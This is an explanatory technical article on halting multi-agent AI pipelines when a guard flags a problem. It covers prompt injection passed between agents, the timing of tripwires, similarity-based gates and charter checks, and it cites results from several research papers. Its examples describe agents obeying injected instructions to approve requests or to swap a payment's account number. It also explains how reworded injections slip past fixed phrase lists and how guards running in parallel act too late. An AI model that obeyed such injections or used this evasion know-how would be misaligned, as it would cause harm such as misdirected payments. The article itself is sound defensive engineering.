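# Halting a multi-agent pipeline when a guard agent flags a problem: stop signals and how they fail

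## What a guard agent, a stop signal and a pipeline are

A multi-agent pipeline is a system in which several AI agents pass work to one another, in a chain or a branching graph. An agent is a program that lets a large language model (a model trained to produce text) operate tools such as a mailbox, a database or a payment service. A run is one execution of the pipeline on one request. A handoff is any point where an agent receives text or data from a user, a tool, a memory store or another agent.

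Many pipelines include a guard agent, a component that inspects handoffs or proposed actions and returns a verdict. It is often itself a language model. A verdict that something is wrong is called a flag. A stop signal is the message, exception or command then used to halt part or all of the pipeline. Stopping is meant to prevent harmful effects, meaning changes outside the pipeline such as a payment, an email or a command to a device. These can be hard to reverse. Recovering a bank transfer from the wrong account, for example, is harder than deleting a bad draft that never left the pipeline.

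### How bad output travels

A language model receives its standing instructions, the user's request, web pages and messages from other agents as one stretch of text, and it has no dependable way of telling which parts are instructions and which are only material to work on. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads. The agent may then follow them as if they came from its user. The injection is direct when the attacker types it into the user's input field, and indirect when it is in a document, a search result or the output of a tool. Telling the agent in its standing instructions to ignore such text helps only a little because, as Microsoft points out in its account of agent controls, those instructions are in the same stream as the attacker's.

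In a pipeline, one agent's output is the next agent's input, so harm can continue after the agent that read the bad text has stopped. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a six-agent workflow in which a compliance agent receives a tool result telling it to ignore its constraints and approve all requests. The agent sends an approval to the orchestrator, which divides up the work and forwards the approval without checking it again. The approval is tainted, meaning that an agent produced it after reading bad text. It looks like an ordinary message to the agents downstream. According to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), traffic between agents is typically trusted and unfiltered. OWASP (2025), a software security foundation, put both insecure communication between agents and cascading failures in its top ten risks for agentic applications.

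The natural place for a guard is the user's first message, but a guard there never inspects the results that tools return later. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support system where the hidden instruction is in an order record or a saved note, which the user didn't write. Developers can easily overlook this gap because a toolkit's "input guardrail" may cover less than its name suggests. *Guardrails and human review*, OpenAI's guide to its toolkit for building agents, warns that input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. It advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

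How often injection succeeds by each route is less settled. Paul and Nandy attacked a pipeline for analysing financial documents, whose agents already had instructions to reject unauthorised requests. Injection succeeded in 19% of attempts through user input, 31% through messages between agents, and 43% through tool outputs. These figures are the worst results from three models that are now old (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B), and the researchers reworked payloads that failed, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. The ranking of the routes may not hold either. On two small open models without a guard, Hossain and colleagues found that direct injection succeeded 80% and 77% of the time, and attacks through tool outputs only 7% and 0%. A check on the first message can therefore help a lot, but it covers only one of several routes.

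### Detecting, signalling and enforcing

Stopping a pipeline involves three separate jobs: detecting the problem, signalling the parts of the pipeline that should stop, and making them stop. An enforcement point does the last job. It is code that can refuse an action regardless of what the agent's model outputs.

In simple designs the three follow so closely that they look like one. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the reference page for the same toolkit, describes a guard function that returns a result with a true-or-false field, the tripwire. If the field is true, the runner (the code that drives the agents) throws an error and halts execution. But by default the guard runs alongside the agent to save time, so the agent may already have run tools when the tripwire fires. In that case the effect happens even though the detection was correct and the signal went out. Developers can make the agent wait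 for the guard instead, but this slows the run.

Other designs deliberately separate the jobs. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* defines a component that receives a snapshot of the agent's situation and returns a verdict "that the host enforces", where the host is the application that runs the agent. Classifiers and other detectors supply evidence, a policy turns the evidence into a decision to allow, warn, deny or escalate, and the host carries out the decision. If the host fails to do so, the verdict provides no protection.

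Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested what happens when a pipeline's judgment fails but its enforcement still works. Their pipeline had four roles: a supervisor, a researcher, a validator that reviews requests, and an executor that acts on a database of email records. They replaced the validator with a compromised routine that always forged an approval. With no further check, the executor carried out all 24 unsafe tasks in each of three repetitions. When the executor also required a signed token and looked up the action in a separate policy, it carried out none of them, even though the validator was still compromised.

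The researchers built the 100% bypass of the validator into the attack, so it doesn't measure how easily reviewers fail. In the main runs, the policy also copied the correct answers from the task labels. A hand-written list of permitted actions, made without those labels, gave the same result. This is more reassuring, although the same group wrote the list. The experiment supports the claim that an enforcement point can still work after the reviewing agent has been bypassed, provided that someone has correctly specified what it should refuse.

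Enforcement can also miss problems. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of a payment protocol for agents, points out that cryptographic mandates protect the execution of a transaction but not the reasoning that produced the mandate. A payment can therefore be valid in form and still go to the wrong party, so a person or system still has to detect the error.

### Three kinds of guard

The guard that takes the fewest resources to run is a fixed rule, such as "refuse any payment to an account that is not in the supplier register". A rule always produces the same result from the same facts, and a person can read it and see why it fired. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared guards for simulated household robots and found that purely rule-based designs took almost no resources to run. However, someone has to foresee the danger and express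 it in code beforehand. The register rule catches a changed account number but not an instruction to pay a genuine supplier twice.

A trained classifier learns from examples of harmful and harmless text. It scores each new text and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent material, and no threshold eliminates both missed attacks and false alarms. Classifiers generalise to new attacks better than rules do, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of guards against jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training). They are also fast. The one that Paul and Nandy placed between agents added 12 milliseconds per message. *AgentTrust* (2026), a proposal for a layer that checks agents' actions, describes classifier guards as known to degrade on material unlike their training data and under simple evasions.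 Many classifiers also inspect a passage of text in isolation. Microsoft notes that they don't automatically have information about which tool is about to run or what the agent has read so far.

The type of guard that uses the most computation is a language model that reasons before giving a verdict. It can use the user's request, the agent's recent steps and the proposed action together to assess whether the action serves the request. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3-8B, a language model fine-tuned to act as a classifier, took 29 milliseconds and scored 68.8 on harmful requests. GuardReasoner-8B, which writes out its reasoning first, took 792 milliseconds and scored 81.0. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many harmful requests a guard catches with how many of its flags are right.

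A delay of that size matters more in some pipelines than in others. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that its own guard takes about 600 milliseconds per check and runs 4.22 checks per task on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that use tools. This adds two and a half seconds per task, or 7% of the total time, which would hardly matter in an office workflow. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) had a tighter target of under 100 milliseconds per verdict, but settled on a language model with a median of 150 because the smaller models it tried blocked far more legitimate traffic.

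Guard models may be getting faster at reasoning. RealGuard reasons in its internal computation instead of in written text, and its developers report a score of 82.8 in 57 milliseconds. If other groups can reproduce that, speed will no longer be a strong argument for the plain classifier. But a reasoning guard would still be a language model reading the attacker's text, so the same injection that targets the agent could also target the guard.

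Developers combine different kinds of guard. *guardscope* (2026) describes LlamaFirewall as combining a jailbreak detector, a check of the agent's behaviour against its stated goal, and a scanner for insecure code.

### An invoice with a hidden instruction

Suppose a company handles its suppliers' invoices with four agents. A reader extracts the supplier, amount and account number from each invoice. A planner collects these into a payment batch, and a payer sends the payments. A notifier, which works independently of the other three, emails staff about the status of other jobs. Then an invoice arrives with a hidden instruction to replace the supplier's account number with another one.

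*A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework for agents, describes the same attack, in which an invoice that looks legitimate substitutes a different bank account for the vendor's. It notes that employees cannot check every invoice by hand when there are many. *I-HITL* (2026) tested a payment agent with a mailbox that held honest invoices in one condition and malicious ones in another. The malicious invoices added pressure with a 10% late fee and a suspension of service if payment missed the evening cutoff.

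In the example, the guard inspects what the reader passes to the planner, and the planner does not wait for the verdict. The times below are invented.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The reader opens the bad invoice |
| 3 s | The planner reads the reader's output, with the false account number in it |
| 5 s | The guard raises a flag on that output |
| 6 s | The stop is in force: the payer's enforcement point refuses the payment |
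| 8 s | The payer would have committed the payment |

The reaction window is the time between the bad input's arrival and the moment the stop takes effect. In this example it lasts six seconds, five for detection and one for signalling and enforcement. The stop prevents the payment only because it takes effect before the eighth second. If the guard took three seconds longer, its flag would still be correct, but the stop would come too late to prevent the payment.

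The entry at three seconds matters as much as the deadline because once the planner has read the false account number, deleting the reader's output or repairing the reader does not remove the number from the batch. *INFA-Guard* (2026) describes such a case, where a group of agents still collapsed after the defenders had found and corrected the agents that started the attack.

Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, measured such a window in a running smart-home service. A planning agent issued a device schedule with one corrupted entry, an assistant read it, and the error spread through the assistant's memory into its later commands to a desk lamp. When the alert came late, 15 seconds after the assistant began serving users, 15 of 81 tasks were already tainted and seven wrong commands had gone through. Thirteen more wrong commands could still be prevented, the first of them due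 7.6 seconds later (all figures are medians). Cancelling what was already queued would not have been enough, because when the alert fired, agents had issued only one of the 76 effects that a stop could still have prevented. The rest would come from work that had not yet run.

Their system therefore treats each effect as a deadline. It counts a stopping action as useful only if

now + β + L < d,

where d is the earliest time the effect could happen, L is the expected delay in getting a command to the machine concerned, and β is a small allowance for planning. They set L to 400 milliseconds by default and β to 50. Under load, though, the slowest 1% of commands to the busiest machine took about 2.3 seconds or more. A lamp command 7.6 seconds away leaves room for that. A payment due in one second does not, and a design that relies on the average delay will sometimes lose the race.

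### Four views of what should follow a flag

A flag does not by itself determine what to stop. In *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), each safeguard returns only a yes-or-no trigger with a reason, and a separate policy maps the trigger to a response. In the invoice example, four responses each have supporters.

- Halt the whole run, notifier included, as OpenAI's runner does when a tripwire fires.
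- Block only the flagged message or agent and let everything else continue, as ChannelGuard does when it drops a single branch.
- Stop everything the bad output has reached, which here means the planner's batch and the payer but not the notifier, by consulting a provenance record (a log of which agent read which output), as Zhan and colleagues do.
- Send the agent back to correct its work, or hold the payment until a person approves it, which are two of the responses that Kachuee and colleagues provide.

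The choice depends partly on the scope of the stop, meaning how much of the run it covers. A full halt delays every honest supplier in the batch and the status emails, while blocking only the reader leaves the planner with the false account number. The choice also depends on in-flight work, the calls and tasks already started when the signal is sent. Some of these can be stopped only by cooperative cancellation, which works if the receiving code or agent complies. A payer halfway through a call to the bank may not comply.

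A false alarm is a flag on harmless material, and a missed attack is harmful material that passes unflagged. The more often a guard raises false alarms, the more harmless work a drastic response interrupts. A guard that crashes or times out gives no verdict, so the designer has to choose in advance whether the pipeline then continues work (fail-open) or refuses it (fail-closed). After any of the four responses, someone has to confirm that the stop worked, recover payments already sent, and decide what may restart.

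## Halting the whole run at the first flag

When the guard in the invoice pipeline raises its flag at five seconds, the company learns that one message is bad, but not which agents have read it. The planner read the false account number two seconds earlier, and the number could also be in a shared memory store or a draft email to the supplier. Tracing it requires a provenance record, which the pipeline may not keep. Halting the whole run stops every agent, tainted or not, so nobody has to trace anything before the stop.

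A full halt also prevents agents from creating new work. In the smart-home service that Zhan and colleagues tested, nearly all the commands that a stop could still have prevented had not yet been issued. Stopping every agent in time would have prevented them all, without anyone having to predict which agent would issue them.

A full halt is also easy to test and explain. A developer can send in a known bad input and check that the run ends with the expected error. The explanation for a customer or an auditor is that the system found a problem and did nothing further.

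A mistake in OpenAI's documentation shows why the test is worth running. The JavaScript reference page has an example guard that is meant to stop people from getting help with maths homework. The guard uses a model to check whether the request is maths homework, but the code halts the run if the answer is no, so it would let homework through and block everything else. Running the example's test message, a request to solve 2x + 3 = 11, would reveal the mistake. The equivalent example in OpenAI's longer guide has the condition the right way round.

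### How a tripwire ends a run

In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, the Agents SDK, a check on the user's input halts the run in four steps.

1. The runner gives the guard function the same input that it gives the agent.
2. The function examines the input and returns a result. It may be a few lines of code, or it may call a second agent with a small model and ask for a yes or no.
3. If the tripwire field in the result is true, the runner throws an exception, which is an error that interrupts the program's normal sequence.
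4. The run ends and the exception reaches the application that started it. The application can catch the exception and tell the user that a check blocked the request.

The exception takes effect in the runner's code, so the agent's model has no part in this decision. If the guard instead sent the agent a message asking it to stop, the model would have to comply, and an injected instruction could prevent that. The exception ends only that run, so the company's other runs continue, and it does not reverse a payment that has already gone out.

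LangGraph, another toolkit for building agents, can halt the whole run in much the same way. In the LangChain forum thread *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, a developer named gui asked how a guard could immediately stop an agent running beside it. Another user replied that the guard should raise an ordinary exception. LangGraph's runner waits for the first parallel task to finish, and if that task ends in an exception, the runner cancels the others.

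According to the same reply, three alternatives also fail. Calling LangGraph's "interrupt" function, which pauses a run for a person, doesn't cancel the agent, because the runner deliberately excludes interrupts from the logic that cancels other tasks. A later step that collects both results can't stop the agent either, because it starts only after the agent has finished. The agent also can't look up the guard's verdict in the run's shared state while both are working, because LangGraph merges their updates only at the end of the step.

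Developers can also turn the halt off. OpenAI's separate Guardrails library wraps individual calls to a model. According to OpenAI's *Tripwires*, a flag raises an exception by default, but developers can suppress it with one setting. The call then returns the model's reply with the check results, and nothing stops unless the developer's code acts on those results. OpenAI also says that if a check crashes, the library by default continues as though nothing had been flagged.

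### What the checks leave uncovered

A full halt can begin only where a check exists. The SDK's input and output checks cover only the first and last agents, so everything between them depends on tool checks. These apply to function tools, which the developer writes as ordinary functions and registers with the SDK. A tool check can allow a call, reject it, or halt the run by throwing an exception. If the check rejects the call, the SDK skips it and gives the agent a message instead, so the run continues.

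Tool checks do not cover the links between agents, according to OpenAI's *ガードレール*, the Japanese edition of the reference page. When one agent transfers control to another, the SDK presents the transfer to the model as if it were a function tool, but runs it through separate code that skips the tool checks. An agent can also call another agent as a tool, but the SDK does not yet offer a direct way to attach tool checks to that call.

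In the invoice pipeline, assuming that the agents transfer control from one to the next, the built-in checks cover these points:

| Point in the pipeline | Built-in check |
|---|---|
| A clerk's request to the reader | Input check |
| An invoice that the reader fetches with a function tool | Tool check on the result |
| The reader's transfer to the planner | None |
| The planner's transfer to the payer | None |
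| A payment through a function tool | Tool check before the call |
| A payment through a hosted or built-in tool | None |
| The payer's final report | Output check, after the payment |

If the developer sets up only input and output checks, the guard first inspects a harmless request ("process this morning's invoices") and then a report on a payment that has already happened. Nothing the guard inspects before the payment contains the hidden instruction.

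Two tool checks would fix most of this. A check on the output of the invoice-fetching tool can halt the run before the reader's model receives the text, and a check on the payment tool can refuse a changed account number that the first check missed. Neither helps if the payer uses one of the SDK's built-in tools, which include tools for operating a computer and running shell commands. A shell command can also send a payment, so the company would need a check outside the SDK, such as a payment service that refuses accounts missing from the supplier register.

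### Parallel checks can be too late

The main objection to the tripwire is that it can stop the run too late. Checks run in parallel with the agent by default, so a tool may already have acted when the exception ends the run. Users reported this in issue 889 on the project's public issue tracker, and the proposed fix was to run the check before the agent. An October 2025 change to the SDK let developers choose this kind of blocking check, but parallel checks remained the default. OpenAI's Python and JavaScript examples both set the option explicitly. Arcjet, a company that compares its own guard product with OpenAI's, also lists parallel checks as the default.

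OpenAI later fixed faults in the parallel mode. Version 0.8.0 of the Python SDK, released on 5 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), added a fix to cancel the model's task when a parallel input check trips (NewReleases, *pypi openai-agents 0.8.0*). Ten weeks later, version 0.14.1 added a fix to stop streamed runs from executing tools after an input tripwire was already known to have fired (NewReleases, *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1*). In the JavaScript SDK, version 0.4.13 added a fix to make a non-streaming run wait for its parallel input checks before it completes a turn (NewReleases, *github openai/openai-agents-js v0.4.13*).

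Each of these entries is a single line, so they don't show how often the faults occurred or which set-ups they affected. They suggest that in some earlier versions, part of a run could continue after a flag or complete a turn without waiting for the guard's verdict. A developer can test for this with a guard that waits two seconds before raising a flag and a dummy tool that records the time of every call. Even in a corrected version, a tool call that has already started may keep running after the cancellation.

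The invoice example shows how small the margin can be. Suppose a clerk pastes the bad invoice into the request, so the input check does inspect it, and the first agent can make payments. The guard takes 1.2 seconds to reach a verdict, and the payment commits 1.0 second after the agent starts. These times, like the earlier ones, are invented.

| Time | Parallel check | Blocking check |
|---|---|---|
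| 0 s | The guard and the agent start together | The guard starts and the agent waits |
| 1.0 s | The payment commits | The agent is still waiting |
| 1.2 s | The guard raises a flag and the runner ends the run | The guard raises a flag and the agent never starts |

A parallel check prevents an effect only if

g + s < e,

where g is the time the guard takes to reach a verdict, s is the time the stop takes to come into force, and e is the time at which the effect commits, all measured from the moment the guard and the agent start. Here g is 1.2 and e is 1.0, so the check fails however small s is. With a blocking check the agent starts only after a clean verdict, so no effect can come before it.

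A blocking check also delays genuine payments, which commit at 2.2 seconds instead of 1.0. Blocking checks at four points in sequence (the reader's input, the planner's input, the payer's input and the payment call) would add 4.8 seconds in total. The SDK has no built-in check for two of those points, so the developer would have to write those two checks.

A supplier with 30-day payment terms won't notice a 4.8-second delay, but a customer waiting for a reply in a support chat will. The length of the delay depends on the guard. Four blocking checks would add about 0.12 seconds with the fast classifier in RealGuard's comparison and about 3.2 seconds with the slower reasoning model.

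The trade-off between speed and safety weakens the argument for parallel checks in many pipelines. When the guard is fast, a blocking check adds so little delay that running it in parallel saves almost no time. When the guard is slow, running it in parallel saves more time but also gives the agent longer to do damage before the verdict. Parallel checks fit best where the guard is slow and the agent can do nothing irreversible in its first few seconds, for example because it only reads documents and writes drafts. OpenAI similarly recommends blocking checks when the cost or risk of starting the main agent is too high.

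A parallel check that usually finishes before the payment goes through may finish too late when the guard is under heavy load, and a test on a quiet server might never reveal the problem. A blocking check makes the agent wait for the result, so it doesn't depend on the guard being faster than the agent.

As a compromise, the guard and the agent can start together, with the payment tool waiting for the guard's verdict before it commits anything. This keeps most of the speed. In the example, an honest payment would go out just after 1.2 seconds instead of at 2.2, and the bad payment would not go out. The developer would have to write this hold and apply it to every tool that has an effect, because any tool without it could still act before the verdict.

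### When the user is already reading the output

Holding the payment tool does not help when the harmful effect is text that a person has read. Many applications stream a language model's reply, showing each token (a word or part of a word) as soon as it arrives. If a guard finds a problem in the reply, the runner can stop the rest, but the user has already seen the beginning. *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (tianpan.co, 2026) gives the example of a guard that correctly flags a leaked email address at token 200, when the first 200 tokens are already on the screen.

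Suppose the payer streams a summary of the batch to a clerk, who copies the false account number into the bank's website and pays the invoice by hand. Halting the run has no effect on that payment.

The Guardrails library does not stream by default, so the user sees nothing until every check has finished. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* explains that if a developer turns streaming on, the input checks still run first, but the output checks run while the text is appearing. It warns that "violative content may briefly appear before guardrails trigger". The Agents SDK is riskier in this respect because its input checks run in parallel with the agent by default, so streamed text can reach the user before the guard has finished checking even the request.

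Theory Delta's *Enabling streaming in the OpenAI Agents SDK* (2026) goes further and claims that the SDK's guardrails block nothing once streaming is on. Its evidence is a reading of the version 0.11.1 source code, without a test run, and OpenAI's decision to close a request about streaming as "not planned". The claim is too strong, because a blocking input check finishes before the model produces its first token and can still prevent the whole reply. It does hold for output checks, which inspect the final output after the user has read most of it.

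Waiting for the complete reply avoids the problem, but users notice the delay. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a comparison of 20 requests to GPT-4o. The first token took 0.55 seconds on average with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it, and the wait without streaming ranged from 0.45 to 7.42 seconds. These figures give only a rough idea of the delay, because they come from one older model and a timing script that NVIDIA describes as very basic.

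A compromise is to release the text in chunks. The guard holds back each chunk, checks it, and lets the user see it only if it is clean. tianpan.co reports that NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit uses chunks of 200 tokens by default and also gives the guard the 50 tokens before each chunk. The guard needs this overlap because it often can't recognise a problem from a fragment. For example, "john" could be a name in an ordinary sentence or the start of an email address. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Amazon's Bedrock service buffers streamed replies in this way by default.

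The overlap helps the guard detect a violation that crosses a boundary, but the part in the earlier chunk has already been released. The harm depends on the content. Half an account number is useless to the clerk, whereas the first half of a false medical claim may be enough to act on. Larger chunks mean fewer boundaries and give the guard more context, but the user waits longer for each one.

Buffering is usually less of a problem between agents, because nobody is watching the text appear. A planner that needs the supplier, the amount and the account number can't do much with half of the reader's output. The pipeline can hold that output until the guard has finished and still stream the final summary to the clerk in checked chunks.

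## Blocking only the flagged message or agent

A flag usually concerns one message. If one of 40 invoices contains a hidden instruction, supporters of a narrower stop see no reason to delay the other 39. A check at every handoff can drop the bad message before the next model reads it, while all other branches continue.

These checks have to be blocking, because dropping a message is useless once the next agent has read it. Dropping the invoice text before the reader receives it keeps the hidden instruction out of the reader's context. If the guard drops the reader's output instead, the instruction remains in that context, and the reader may repeat the false number in its next message.

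### How ChannelGuard checks a message

Hossain and colleagues built ChannelGuard for a pipeline in which a planner splits a question into subtasks for three workers. Each worker reads a tool result and entries from a shared memory, and a synthesizer combines the workers' answers. ChannelGuard's checks, which they call gates, all handle text the same way.

1. The gate splits the text into sentences. A small encoder model on the local machine turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
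2. It compares each sentence with 20 known attack phrases. Ten are attempts to override the agent's instructions, five imitate system messages or fake a reset, and five target tools or memory.
3. It takes the highest similarity between any sentence and any phrase as the risk score of the whole text.
4. If the score is 0.60 or more, the gate blocks the text. From 0.42 up to 0.60 it keeps only the first two sentences. Below 0.42 it passes the text unchanged.

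The score is

risk(t) = max cos(e(s), e(b)),

where t is the text, s is any of its sentences, b is any phrase on the list, and e turns each of them into a vector. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common.

Taking the maximum sentence score prevents a long harmless passage from diluting the score of one bad sentence. Suppose an invoice has four sentences that score 0.10, 0.15, 0.70 and 0.05. Their average is 0.25, which would pass, but the maximum is 0.70, so the gate blocks the text.

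This calculation doesn't follow instructions, so an attacker can't change the gate's verdict by writing instructions to it, as they might with a language model guard. The gate also takes only about 5 milliseconds. But it recognises attack wording, not false facts. An invoice with a false account number in the usual place would probably score low, so the company would still need a rule that checks the number against the supplier register.

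The middle band is a weak part of the design because the gate keeps the first two sentences whatever they contain, so shortening removes a harmful instruction only if it comes later. When the gate shortened a user's input during an attack, the attack failed in 77% of cases on GPT-5, 51% on Qwen and 41% on Llama. No attack succeeded after the gate shortened a tool output, but this happened only 57 times across the three models. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the input gate should block the input instead of shortening it, or score the remaining text again, but they tested neither. Shortening could also disrupt legitimate tasks, since the first two sentences of an invoice may not include the amount.

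### Where the gates are and how much each one stops

The gates cover six kinds of handoff. The verifier in the table is a separate model that rates the safety of each worker's answer.

| Handoff | Blocks in the tests |
|---|---|
| User's request to the planner | Direct injection: 26 of 30 on Qwen, 25 on Llama, 21 on GPT-5 |
| Planner's subtask to a worker | Few |
| Worker's answer to memory and the verifier | Attacks that altered a subtask: 23 of 30 on Qwen, 15 on Llama |
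| Tool result to a worker | All 30 attacks on each of five models |
| Memory entry to a worker | All 90 attacks of three kinds on Qwen, and all 90 on Llama |
| Combined answers to the synthesizer | None at the default threshold |

How much a block stops depends on which gate issues it. If the first gate blocks the user's request, the whole run ends with a fixed refusal, because every later step depends on that request. If a gate blocks a subtask or a worker's answer, that branch ends before another model call, and the other workers continue. In the published pseudocode, a block on a tool result or a memory entry removes only that item, and the worker runs without it.

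Ending a branch early also saves computation. With the gates on, runs with direct injection finished 4.3 times faster on Qwen and 3.1 times faster on Llama, mostly because the pipeline refused at once instead of working through the attacker's request.

### What the gates stopped and missed

Hossain and colleagues carried out more than 5,700 runs with five agent models. GPT-5 ran behind Microsoft Azure's content filter. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open models run on a laptop (Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B) had no provider filter. Most combinations of model, attack and defence used 30 questions. An attack succeeded if it made a harmless marker appear in the final answer.

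The table gives success rates first without ChannelGuard, then with it. The Claude models are missing because the researchers tested them only against tool and memory attacks, none of which succeeded.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 33% → 17% | 80% → 3% | 77% → 10% |
| Injection through a tool's output | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Reworded direct injection | 67% → 67% | 63% → 60% | 57% → 57% |

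The fall in direct injection on the two open models is much too large to be chance. The fall on GPT-5 could be chance, since only seven questions had a different outcome with the gates on, six better and one worse. With 30 questions, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

The gate blocked all 30 tool-output attacks on every model, but only two of them had succeeded without it, both on Qwen. The test shows that the gate recognises this kind of text, but little about how much harm it prevents. A mock tool made each attack by adding one of five fixed injections to a true statement, and output from real services would be more varied.

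Three of the phrase list's 20 entries also contained the test's own marker, and one of those entries was the closest match in nearly half of all blocks on the open models. The researchers replaced the marker with a random token to check whether the gates were responding only to it. The gates still blocked 90 of 90 tool and memory attacks on Qwen and 88 of 90 on Llama, so the surrounding wording was probably enough. A list without the marker would test this more clearly.

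Reworded attacks are the main weakness. ChannelGuard hardly affected them, because its list is fixed and a sentence can have the same intent without resembling any phrase on it. The researchers also calculated how close each block came to being a miss. To first order, a sentence with similarity c to a listed phrase falls below the threshold if its vector moves by

(c − 0.60) / √(1 − c²).

A sentence that scores 0.70 has a margin of 0.14, which was also the median margin at the user's input. The median margin at tool outputs was between 0.46 and 0.50. The input gate's blocks were therefore more fragile, even though that gate provided most of the defense against direct injection.

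A different detector, a classifier based on Claude, reduced the success rate of reworded attacks to 0% on both open models and to 43% on GPT-5. But it inspected only the user's input, so it couldn't protect a worker from a bad tool result. Hossain and colleagues suggest combining an input classifier with gates between the agents, but they haven't tested the combination.

### The threshold and false alarms

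The researchers varied the threshold and measured how often direct injection succeeded. The numbers in brackets are how many of 30 runs a gate blocked.

| Threshold | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 0.835 | 77% (0) | 70% (0) |
| 0.775 | 60% (4) | 57% (4) |
| 0.70 | 30% (13) | 33% (14) |
| 0.60 | 3% (26) | 10% (25) |
| 0.55 | 3% (26) | 10% (27) |
| 0.15 | 0% (30) | 0% (30) |

Lowering the threshold to 0.60 gives most of the benefit. This test used only attacks, so it didn't measure how much harmless text a stricter threshold would block. At 0.15 the gates stopped every attack, but they would probably stop a lot of harmless text too, since ordinary sentences can easily reach such a low similarity.

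At the default threshold, the pipeline blocked or refused none of 30 harmless questions on either open model and one of 30 on GPT-5. The gates may not have caused that one, because GPT-5 refused two without them. Accuracy on 30 maths problems didn't change on any of the three models. These results are encouraging, but with samples this small, zero false alarms in 30 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. The questions also came from a general-knowledge test. Business documents are full of legitimate instructions, so they may resemble the attack phrases more often.

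An attack success rate means little without a false-alarm rate. One rival defence, a perplexity filter, blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. It reduced the success rate of every attack on GPT-5 to 0% by blocking every input, including all 30 harmless questions.

### A low attack rate may come from something else

Hossain and colleagues also recorded which component stopped each attack. They pooled 90 tool and memory attacks per model. Without ChannelGuard, none succeeded on GPT-5, but Azure's filter stopped 54 of them and the model handled the other 36. On the two Claude models and on Llama, the model handled all 90. Qwen handled 84, and the other six attacks succeeded.

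They call this "borrowed safety" because the application benefits from protection its developer doesn't control. If a company moved from GPT-5 on Azure to one of the open models, tool and memory attacks might succeed about as often as before, while the success rate of direct injection rose from about one in three to about four in five. A test that covered only tool and memory attacks would miss that increase.

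With ChannelGuard on, the gates stopped all 90 attacks on both Qwen and Llama. The attack success rate on Llama was already zero without ChannelGuard, but the protection now came from code that the developer can inspect and keep when the model changes. The scoring slightly favours the gates because it attributes a failed attack to them whenever any gate blocked something during the run, even if the model would have ignored the attack anyway.

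The gates' results also depend partly on the model. A gate treats the same text the same way, but agents write some of the text it checks. In one memory attack, which used invented records of the user's consent, the memory gate blocked 20 of 30 runs on GPT-5, 11 on Qwen and none on Llama, which resisted the attack without the gate's help.

A developer who relies on blocking single messages therefore needs to log which component stopped each attack and run at least one round of tests without the provider's filter. Otherwise, a gate that never blocks anything can appear to work because the provider's filter is stopping the attacks.

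### Rules about who may send what

ChannelGuard compares text with attack phrases, so it can't detect an ordinary-looking message that the receiving agent isn't allowed to receive. MAS-Guard, by Kachuee and colleagues, adds checks for this. Inside each agent whose code the developer can modify, a language model checks for injected instructions in user messages and tool results, and for tool calls that don't serve the user's request. Across the whole system, the developer writes a charter for each agent that sets out the agent's role, the formats and topics it may send or receive, and the capabilities it may use. A separate configuration lists the permitted routes between agents. Ordinary code enforces the routes, formats and capabilities, and a language model checks whether a message's content fits the charters.

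Kachuee and colleagues tested MAS-Guard on six sets of tasks, four of them for multi-agent systems.

| Agent model | Attack success | Success on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.1% → 4.8% | 50.0% → 48.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 30.6% → 4.2% | 50.7% → 50.2% |
| Grok-4.3 | 30.9% → 8.8% | 59.0% → 58.4% |

Switching off parts of the system showed why both layers are useful. With GPT-5.6-Terra, using only the checks inside single agents reduced overall attack success to 7.8%. But on ACIArena, a test in which injected instructions spread from agent to agent, those checks reduced it only from 24.0% to 23.8%. Adding the language model's checks of messages against charters reduced it to 12.0%. The checks in ordinary code contributed little in these tests because most attacks used permitted routes and valid formats.

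In one test, an assistant sent a reviewer a draft letter that contained a made-up social security number. The checks inside the agent allowed the message because it looked like a normal draft. The charter check blocked it, and the run still completed its task, which is the result supporters of a narrow stop hope for.

MAS-Guard's protection depends heavily on the quality of the charters. The researchers had an AI coding agent write them from each benchmark's documentation and from sample tasks not used in the final test. For the privacy tests, a program filled in each case's charter with the exact fields that an agent could share. A company with vaguer rules should expect weaker protection. The charter checks also blocked a harmless request that contained only permitted fields. If the checks exceed an optional time limit, MAS-Guard lets the message through.

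### What the next agent receives after a block

When a guard drops a message, the next agent may handle the gap badly. Kachuee and colleagues describe a harmless task in which one agent looked up five department names and another was to email them to an auditor. A rival guard, AgentDoG-1.5, blocked the internal message containing the names. The email still went out, but it told the auditor that the data were unavailable. In the invoice pipeline, a planner that never receives one invoice might treat the batch as complete and leave the supplier unpaid without anyone noticing.

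A single message can also contain both the real task and the attack. In another test, a user's request for a summary of quantum computing research ended with an injected instruction. MAS-Guard blocked the whole request, which stopped the attack but also prevented the summary.

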